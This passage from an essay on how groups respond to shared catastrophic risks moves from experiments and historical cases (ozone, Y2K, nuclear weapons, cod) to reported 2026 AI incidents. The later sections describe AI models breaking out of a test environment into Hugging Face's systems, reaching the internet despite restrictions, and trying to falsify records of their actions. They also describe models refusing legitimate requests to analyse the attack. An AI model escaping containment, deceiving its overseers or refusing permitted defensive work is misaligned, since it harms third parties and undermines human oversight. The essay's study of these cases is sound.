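The payoffs explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a player who withheld one €1 chip could cost themselves and everyone else €15 each. With an uncertain threshold, each extra chip above 100 reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the usual €0.05, a €1 chip returned €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. Each player therefore did better by leaving the buying to others, even though everyone would have been better off if they had all bought more.

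This experiment is perhaps the clearest evidence that a group's result is a poor guide to how sensible its members are. Similar students at the same university avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 groups under one set of rules and in none of 20 under another. An observer might have thought the students wise or short-sighted, depending on which set of groups they saw. Trusting people's individual judgement is therefore not enough reason to trust what they will do together, and a bad outcome doesn't show that anyone was irrational.

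AI resembles the version with an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. The experiment suggests that finding this threshold would be more useful than establishing exactly how bad the result would be, since uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation. The threshold doesn't have to be known exactly. By the same arithmetic, a €1 chip would have paid for itself if the range of possible thresholds had been narrower than about 16 chips instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg found in a 2014 follow-up that cooperation recovered when they narrowed the range enough.

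If scientists can't reduce the uncertainty, negotiators can change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty, which can make joining worthwhile even for a country that cares little about the danger. Talking may also help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. These messages encouraged cooperative players to persist after a bad start but had no effect on committed free riders. An AI agreement would need another way to deal with companies or countries that behave this way.

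### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail and people needed either private property or rules they agreed to enforce on one another.

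In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen who had fought over the best fishing spots eventually listed the spots, drew lots for them each September, and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisherman due a good spot had a strong reason to notice if someone else took it.

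Ostrom also compared communities that had failed with those that had succeeded, to find out which conditions helped. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for these conditions. Laboratory research on cooperation supports similar conclusions. *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin's background paper for the World Bank, recommends prompt public information about who is cooperating, and ways to punish non-cooperators without abandoning cooperation altogether.

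The table compares some of Ostrom's conditions with the situation of companies developing advanced AI.

| Condition that helps people manage a commons | How well AI development meets it |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Partly. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but others can copy a model once its developer publishes it |
| Users can monitor each other | Partly. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside what they are running |
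| Penalties start small and grow for repeat offenders | Possible within a country, but much harder between rival powers |
| The people affected help to make the rules | Doubtful. Companies could write rules together, but most of the people at risk work for none of them |
| Higher authorities let users make their own rules | Uncertain. Competition law might treat an agreement to slow down as illegal collusion |

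Ostrom's evidence refutes the idea that a shared resource always leads to ruin. Hardin largely accepted this, and wrote in 1998 that he should have specified an "unmanaged" commons. But Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so we can't use them to estimate how often communities succeed. Most of the communities were also small, with members who knew each other and expected their children to use the same land or water.

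Ostrom and several colleagues warned in 1999 that global problems would be harder to solve than local ones. Countries can refuse to join an agreement, change may come too quickly for people to learn from experience, and there is only one planet to experiment on. The fishermen of Alanya took about ten years of trial and error to settle on their system, and a bad season during that time only reduced their catch. Anyone who cites Ostrom as a reason for optimism about AI needs to explain how companies and governments will get that much practice, or how they can manage without it.

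## How past warnings of disaster turned out

The fishermen of Alanya had about ten years to get their system right. People facing a new danger may have less time, so both sides of the argument about AI look at how people handled past dangers. Optimists tend to cite the ozone layer and the Y2K bug, while pessimists tend to cite climate change and COVID-19. But a disaster that didn't happen counts in humanity's favour only if the danger was real and the response helped to prevent it.

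### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and losing 1% of it would, by a 1971 estimate, cause an extra 7,000 cases of skin cancer a year.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describes how differently Americans and Europeans responded to the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. An executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told the US Senate that the theory was speculative. But American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. European governments, which faced less public pressure and feared losing jobs, did little beyond adopting voluntary codes.

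In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but governments tightened it several times, and every country has now ratified it. The UN's weather agency expects the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066 (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

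The ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years. Unusual winds caused this, and the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. MIT News reports that a 2025 study was the first to show with high statistical confidence that the ozone layer's long-term recovery is mainly due to the cut in these chemicals.

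*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimates what the response achieved by simulating a world that never regulated CFCs. In the simulation, 67% of the ozone was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern summers. This is strong evidence that the danger was real. However, the simulation assumes that production would have grown by 3% a year for decades with no attempt to limit it. If the 1987 talks had failed, people would almost certainly have tried again, so the treaty itself deserves less credit than the simulation suggests.

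Cutting CFCs was also unusually attractive. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting them even if no other country did, so it didn't face a collective action problem. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont stood to earn more from substitutes under an international treaty. The episode shows that people can act on an invisible danger that experts predicted, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so when it requires large sacrifices.

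People were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Rowland and Molina, pointed out that industry could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone much faster, and Crutzen thought using it would have opened holes in the ozone layer all over the world in the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain them.

### Y2K

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* puts the cost of preparing for this at about $100 billion in the United States and $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money prevented a disaster or was wasted.

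The best evidence of wasted Y2K spending comes from countries that did little to prepare. In September 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. All three escaped serious trouble. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

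Defenders of the spending have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Countries that started late could also install corrected software that earlier customers had already paid for. Some failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* says that an Italian court system erased its records for 1999 and 15% of small French businesses had malfunctions, although 32 countries officially reported no incidents.

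These replies explain why late starters did well, but they also suggest that early starters spent too much. If 15% of small businesses can have a malfunction without most people noticing, many repairs could safely have waited. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that fixing such systems after they failed would have been cheaper. That argument doesn't apply to power stations or hospitals. In 2000, a Sheffield hospital computer with the bug miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The danger was probably real but smaller than people feared, and the response probably prevented a good deal of trouble but cost too much.

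Y2K is also a rare case in which somebody recorded a prediction of how well others would cope. The Senate committee was too pessimistic, which fits Schubert's theory of sleepwalk bias. But it may have overestimated the bug rather than underestimated how well the Italians would respond, and it admitted afterwards that good information about foreign preparations had been hard to get.

### Forecasts of famine

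Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people that decade, but India's wheat harvest had already grown from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new varieties that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico.

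Ehrlich's prediction may be the clearest example of sleepwalk bias, since he explicitly ruled out an effective response while one was under way. It wasn't self-defeating, because Borlaug had started work in 1944, before Ehrlich made the prediction.

Fear of overpopulation also led governments to do great harm. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, although the average number of children per woman had already more than halved during the 1970s. The warning was too pessimistic about how much food farmers could grow, and officials overreacted to it.

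### Nuclear weapons

In June 1945, before the first nuclear test, a group of scientists led by James Franck warned the American government that using the bomb without notice would start an arms race. The race followed, and by 1986 there were about 70,000 warheads. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is better than many informed people expected. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said some were certain to go off within ten years. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today.

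It is hard to know how much of humanity's success in avoiding nuclear war was due to skill. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack, but he told his commanders it was a false alarm before he knew that it was. *People will try to make ASI* cites this and about 20 other close calls as evidence that humanity has handled nuclear weapons badly. Somebody did stop the mistake each time, but people can't rely on someone like Petrov being on duty.

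The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence of how likely one was. The table shows the chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war, if the risk had been the same every year.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only two to one. In his work for MIRI on how policy-makers might handle AGI, Jonah Sinick thought that even a 1% chance of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ending in all-out war counted against the leaders involved, because they had every personal reason to avoid one. This casts some doubt on Krueger's argument that leaders will act to save their own lives. But after the crisis, frightened leaders set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and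 banned most nuclear tests in 1963.

By January 2025 the number of nuclear warheads had fallen to about 12,200. Treaties helped, but most of the decline followed the end of the Cold War, which hardly anyone had planned. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired without a replacement.

### Climate change

The first credible warning about carbon dioxide came in 1897, according to the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Scientists were confident by the 1990s that people were warming the planet, but emissions kept growing. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, when the world was about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century.

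Expected warming has fallen, however. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their promises. The United States left the agreement two months later. Part of the improvement comes from cheap solar power, which governments made possible by subsidising it when it was expensive. For years the International Energy Agency forecast far too little solar power. This supports the view that forecasters underestimate remedies, though those in the 2022 tournament overestimated carbon capture.

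Sunstein attributes the contrast with ozone to self-interest. Influential studies suggested that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States a lot and bring it little, and the country never ratified it. Britain was slow to act on CFCs, which it exported, but was keener to act on climate. Differences in wisdom are a less plausible explanation, because Americans would have to have been wiser than Britons about ozone but more foolish about climate.

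MIRI thought climate change was a bad guide to how policy-makers would respond to AGI, because the worst effects of climate change fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less reason to act. The slow response to climate change is therefore less discouraging about AI than it may seem, provided leaders believe that AI threatens them personally.

### Pandemics and risky virus research

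Experts had warned for decades that a serious pandemic would come. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many other rich countries. Vaccines were the main success. The fastest development of any earlier vaccine had taken about four years, and in spring 2020 many experts thought it optimistic to expect a COVID-19 vaccine within 12 to 18 months. Britain authorised the first fully tested one less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

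Governments have learned unevenly since then. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement, but put off the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. In August 2025 the United States cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, and in January 2026 it left the WHO.

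Governments can also overreact to warnings. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. The vaccine caused some deaths, and the false alarm probably made officials more reluctant to act on later warnings.

The history of dangerous laboratory research is less simple than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they call COVID-19 a wasted warning, because a few small accidents had earlier led to tighter rules. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham caught smallpox, probably from a laboratory in the same building, and died. Over the next few years, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox samples or gave them up, until only two official collections remained. In 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research,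 which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In 2017, before the pandemic, it allowed the funding again, subject to review.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They missed their September deadline. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges in a note that the United States seems inclined to stop paying for such research, but says there has been almost no international coordination. This supports a narrower version of the pessimists' claim, that people can respond to a warning shot but the response may be slow, limited to one country and easy to reverse.

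### The Newfoundland cod

Cod had supported Newfoundland for almost five hundred years when foreign trawlers began to take huge catches in the 1960s. The stock shrank badly, and in 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The warning had led to action, but many Canadians concluded that the problem had been foreigners, and the government encouraged its own fleet to expand.

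In the 1980s inshore fishermen complained that the cod were getting smaller and scarcer. Government scientists thought the stock was growing, partly because they relied on the catches of trawlers, which could still find dense shoals. In 1986 biologists working for the inshore fishermen argued that the official estimates were too high. The government scientists came to agree, and their advice implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but ministers allowed 235,000 because they feared job losses.

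In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. It expected the closure to last two years, but didn't reopen a commercial fishery until 2024, and then only a small one with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. It raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. Overfishing was probably the main cause of the collapse, but some scientists think unusually cold water contributed, so a better response might not have saved every job.

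The case is troubling because the government had so many advantages, including control of most of the fishing grounds, its own scientists and the experience of having seen the stock shrink once before. It delayed partly because of bad estimates of the number of fish, and then because it was unwilling to accept definite job losses to avoid the possible loss of the whole fishery.

### Why the record is hard to read

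A warning can be right or wrong, and people can respond adequately or not. Three of the four combinations look much the same afterwards.

| | People respond adequately | People don't |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | No disaster | Disaster |
| **The danger isn't real** | No disaster, but wasted effort | No disaster |

Suppose that 100 warnings are followed by ten disasters. Perhaps 50 of the dangers were real and people averted 40 of them, or 80%. Or perhaps only ten were real and people averted none. The number of disasters is the same in both cases, so counting disasters doesn't show how well people responded to the real dangers. That requires evidence about what would have happened if people hadn't acted, such as the ozone simulation or the experience of countries that neglected Y2K.

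Luck can determine whether a warning looks right in hindsight. In 1980 Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. They became cheaper, and Simon won. Researchers who checked the other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them, though people have cited Simon's win ever since as proof that shortages solve themselves.

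Writers also choose which past warnings to discuss. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy examine experts whose correct predictions others ignored. According to a 2018 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, Clarke and Eddy chose their cases with above-average skill but never convincingly explained how. Such a book can show that people sometimes ignore good warnings, but not how often they do.

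Humanity's survival is weak evidence that the risk of extinction was low, because anyone able to look back will find that humanity survived, however large the risk was. Near misses are more informative. This problem matters less for the nuclear figures above, since most nuclear wars would have left survivors to write about them.

### Attempts at a fair sample

Nobody seems to have taken all the steps needed for a fair study of past warnings. Such a study would start with warnings written down before anyone knew the outcome, such as every warning in a decade of official hearings and scientific journals, including those that attracted no attention. Researchers who didn't know what happened next would record how serious each danger looked and what response the writer expected. Others would then judge whether the danger was real, what people did about it and how much that helped.

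The closest attempt to measure how past warnings turned out is by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who examined 31 controversial health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. Heavy media promotion made no difference to how often warnings were right, which fits Andreessen's remark that the size of a cascade doesn't show whether its topic matters.

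Because there are only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The sample also includes only warnings that became public controversies. A reviewer of Mazur for the magazine *Choice* observed that there is no comparable study of warnings that nobody promoted or heeded and that later proved true. The tally also covers only whether the dangers were real, not whether people dealt with them well.

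In the European Environment Agency's collection, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of regulation against a danger that turned out not to exist, and confirmed only four as real examples, including the 1976 swine flu. They concluded that such mistakes are rare. But they excluded alarms that never led to regulation, cases that remained undecided and rules that replaced one risk with another, so their figure doesn't contradict Mazur's. The agency also acknowledges that most of its other case studies are of warnings that people ignored. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency's 2001 volume included no false alarms, though the agency named Y2K as one to consider.

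MIRI's project in 2013 was the only one of these aimed at AI. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features that would make a historical case resemble the arrival of AGI:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Preparing may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
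6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone.

Choosing cases by such a list is fairer than choosing them by how they ended, but few cases met its criteria. MIRI considered solar storms far too small a risk, and the eradication of smallpox only somewhat similar because the disease had been around for millennia. It had barely looked at CFCs or the Cuban missile crisis, and it drew no confident conclusions.

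### Comparing the cases, and where AI fits

| Case | Warning time | Visibility of the harm | Who had to act | Cost of the remedy | Chance to learn from a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 11 years before the hole was news | Invisible, but measurable and easy to picture | A few producers, then every country | Low | Good, because damage was slow and mostly reversible |
| Y2K | Decades, with a fixed deadline | Hidden, but testable | Millions of organisations, mostly separately | High in total, moderate for each | Limited, because most failures would come at once |
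| Nuclear war | Began before the first bomb | Obvious after Hiroshima | Two countries at first, now nine | High, if rivals keep their weapons | Near misses only |
| Climate change | About a century | Gradual | Nearly every country | High, but falling | Some, though the warming lasts for centuries |
| Pandemics | Decades in general, weeks for COVID-19 | Obvious once many people are ill | Every country | Low compared with the losses | Good, if people remember |
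| Newfoundland cod | About 6 years | Hidden under water | Mainly one government | High for fishing towns | Canada had one in the 1970s and misread it |

Whether the people who must act would gain from acting soon seems to matter more than how many decision-makers there are. There were few in the case of the cod, which were not saved, and many in the case of the ozone layer, which began to recover. Six hand-picked cases can't establish this, but it is consistent with Sunstein's explanation and with the laboratory games, in which people cooperated when the rules made it worthwhile.

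People disagree about almost every entry for AI.

| Feature | More hopeful entry | More pessimistic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Years of gradual, public progress | Perhaps months, once AI speeds up AI research |
| Visibility of the harm | Weak systems misbehave first, where people can see it | Systems may behave well until they are dangerous |
| Who has to act | A handful of companies and the governments above them | Rival powers, and eventually anyone with enough hardware |
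| Cost of the remedy | Modest, for testing and sensible rules | Enormous, for giving up more capable AI for years |
| Chance to learn from a first failure | Many small accidents | Possibly none |

If all the hopeful entries are right, AI risk is a problem rather like ozone depletion. The pessimistic entries make it more like a nuclear arms race in which the first accident could leave no chance to recover. People who think the danger is mostly imaginary would compare it to the famines Ehrlich predicted. Comparing how humanity responded to past dangers can't show that they are wrong, because they dispute whether there is anything to respond to.

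The cost of the remedy depends on what AI safety requires. If tests and modest precautions are enough, companies may even profit from safer products, as DuPont hoped to profit from substitutes for CFCs. If safety requires a long halt, companies have no substitute to sell and look more like trawler owners. *People will try to make ASI* adds that AI offers wealth and excitement until disaster strikes, whereas a bomb is obviously dangerous. But people gave up CFCs, which had also seemed harmless.

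The last row may matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies understand their systems well enough to learn from an accident as NASA did. They also point to American aviation, where investigators examine every crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. Optimists can reply that people can respond to a failure without fully understanding it. Smallpox researchers, for example, gave up their samples even though investigators never established for certain how the virus had escaped in Birmingham. But only two laboratories needed to keep samples, and few people lost money when the others gave theirs up.

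## How governments, companies and the public have responded to AI so far

The historical cases are only indirect evidence about AI. Since 2022, people have been responding to AI itself, and several writers had predicted how they would. To judge those predictions, we need to distinguish between attention, action and adequate action. People pay attention when they notice a danger and talk about it. They act when they change what they do or what others are allowed to do. Their action is adequate only if it reduces the danger enough.

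### Hobbhahn's forecast and Schubert's reply

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote a story about how the next few decades might go. In the story's 2030s, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and somebody uses it to design a pathogen that is released at Dubai's airport and kills about 1,000 people. No major law follows, and the public forgets the attack within a week. Another AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. People in the story worry about such incidents, but even those that cause billions of dollars of damage stay in the news for only a few days, like an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

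Hobbhahn thought people would demand regulation of AI companies, and that governments would respond with laws that achieved almost nothing, partly because the companies paid so much tax. He said he wasn't confident in this story.

Schubert disagreed with Hobbhahn on three points. He thought that the public would worry more, that governments were stronger and commercial incentives weaker, and that the official response would be less misdirected. These are roughly predictions about attention, action and adequate action. On the first, he argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them expect a series of worse ones. He expected harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year to frighten them much more.

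The comparison may also have understated the response to oil spills. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the United States suspended deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the agency that had regulated it.

### The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test. The damage seems to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, so this was a much smaller event than the ones Hobbhahn had imagined. If he was right about how quickly people forget news, we would expect most people to have forgotten it by August.

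The day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether it would finally lead to regulation. Some experts had thought that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. The article quoted Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, as saying the incident should be a wake-up call.

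The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, reports that two US representatives unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make large developers report safety incidents and build ways to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A second bill, the Frontier Act, would let the government suspend even the internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Each bill had one Democratic and one Republican sponsor, although Hobbhahn had expected party politics to derail AI safety. However, most bills never become law.

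The story also stayed in the news. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes how their 91-page report set off new alarm more than a month after the original disclosure. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic followed in September. By October, a series of incidents and warnings from inside the industry had made AI safety a mainstream debate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

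However, people can only pay attention to incidents that someone discloses. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail afterwards. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in at least one case as early as April, without anyone at Anthropic noticing. Schubert was right about how people react to a known incident, but there may be others nobody has found.

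### What the employees' letter asked for

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and people kept signing it after publication. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), listed 1,171 names on 29 July. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August, and Platformer later reported nearly 1,400. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

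The letter says that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

The letter asks for the means to slow AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that they did not want a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Much of the press missed this distinction. For example, Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Some signatories did want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI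 commented that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Because both groups could sign the letter, it is stronger evidence of broad concern than of agreement on what to do.

Still, far more people signed the 2026 letter than an earlier one about AI risk, which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in June 2024, six of them anonymously, The Hill reported. The comparison exaggerates the growth in support, because the earlier letter asked companies to let their staff criticise them in public, which made it riskier to sign, while many of the 2026 signatories were agreeing with their employers. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, which had already asked the major companies in June to consider a coordinated pause, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.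 OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and worries about its risks, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter raised his hopes of survival, partly because it showed more support than people like him had thought existed. He had apparently been too pessimistic about other people, as Schubert would predict.

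John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, said he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm provided common knowledge and that AI would never have it. The letter came closer to providing it than he had expected, at least among the people who build AI.

### OpenAI's two pauses

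When campaigners asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company paused. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Altman said that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

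The two weeks were already over by then, but other restrictions continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and wrote that much of the work on its next model, Astra, would stay paused until it could move to more secure systems. The company also introduced an emergency rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the training run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI accepted a real expense in doing this, since the monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

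In 2023 OpenAI adopted rules requiring stronger safeguards for a model that was dangerously good at hacking, which is the kind of deliberate alarm Grace suggested. In August 2026 it decided that Astra might be such a model and held work back. But such an alarm is more reliable if someone outside the company controls it, because a company can change its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document that contained them.

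OpenAI's rivals did not all follow. Anthropic said that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up. Meta announced its most capable models in October. Axios concluded in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

The new precautions also failed quickly. In September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). After the July break-in, the company had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging. When it set AI agents to look for weaknesses in those services, they found weaknesses in almost all of them.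 OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no internet access.

OpenAI seems to have learned from this, but late. It removed the remaining connections only after a model had used one, and most of the changes help contain models but don't explain why models try to get out. The pauses also seem to have delayed OpenAI very little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that a public version of Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's best model.

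OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause, because a company that loses control of its models risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. These motives make its restraint less admirable, but perhaps easier for others to copy. Pausing for two weeks to repair a security system is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead for years, which no company has done.

### Whether regulators are fixing the wrong thing

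Klonick thinks the attention itself caused a problem. She argues that OpenAI's account of the break-in made its models sound impressive, as systems so capable and determined that they had fought their way out. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts. She thinks legislators who accept this story will try to restrain a seemingly unstoppable machine, for instance with a kill switch, when they should be dealing with an ordinary company that had turned off safeguards, built a bad enclosure and exposed a third party to harm.

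She would require companies to report incidents, meet security standards in their internal tests, pay for harm they cause to others, and let independent auditors examine how they contain their models. She also warns that bad rules are hard to remove, as the rules behind cookie notices on websites have been.

Her remedies are sensible, and people who disagree about extinction can all support them. But she overstates how much they differ from the kill-switch approach. The AI Kill Switch Act includes incident reporting, and Greg Casar, one of the first members of Congress to respond, asked for independent testing and mandatory disclosure. Her diagnosis also looks incomplete, because METR later found that the agents had tried to falsify records of their actions. A careless company was part of the problem, but better containment would not stop an AI system from trying to deceive the people who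 check on it.

Klonick's argument about where the rules apply is stronger. Most existing and proposed AI laws don't cover what companies do with a model internally, which is where the July incident began. Officials had been controlling the public release of models when the more urgent danger was inside the laboratory. The US government spent part of June and July negotiating over the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in, and OpenAI made it widely available on 9 July.

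Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Kahn and Forlini that American models had refused some legitimate requests for help analysing the attack, because such work looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. A rule that made every model more cautious could therefore leave victims less able to defend themselves.

Investors suspected a different motive, complaining that the leading companies were talking about a slowdown to get their smaller rivals regulated out of business. This is Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers. It is a reason to examine the details of any new rules, though it fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to hold back its own largest training run.

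### Policy in both directions

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most capable AI models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. That year, Barnett cited the order as a sign that society would not ignore AI risk. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and his advisers said they wanted to speed up American AI and leave the industry mostly alone.

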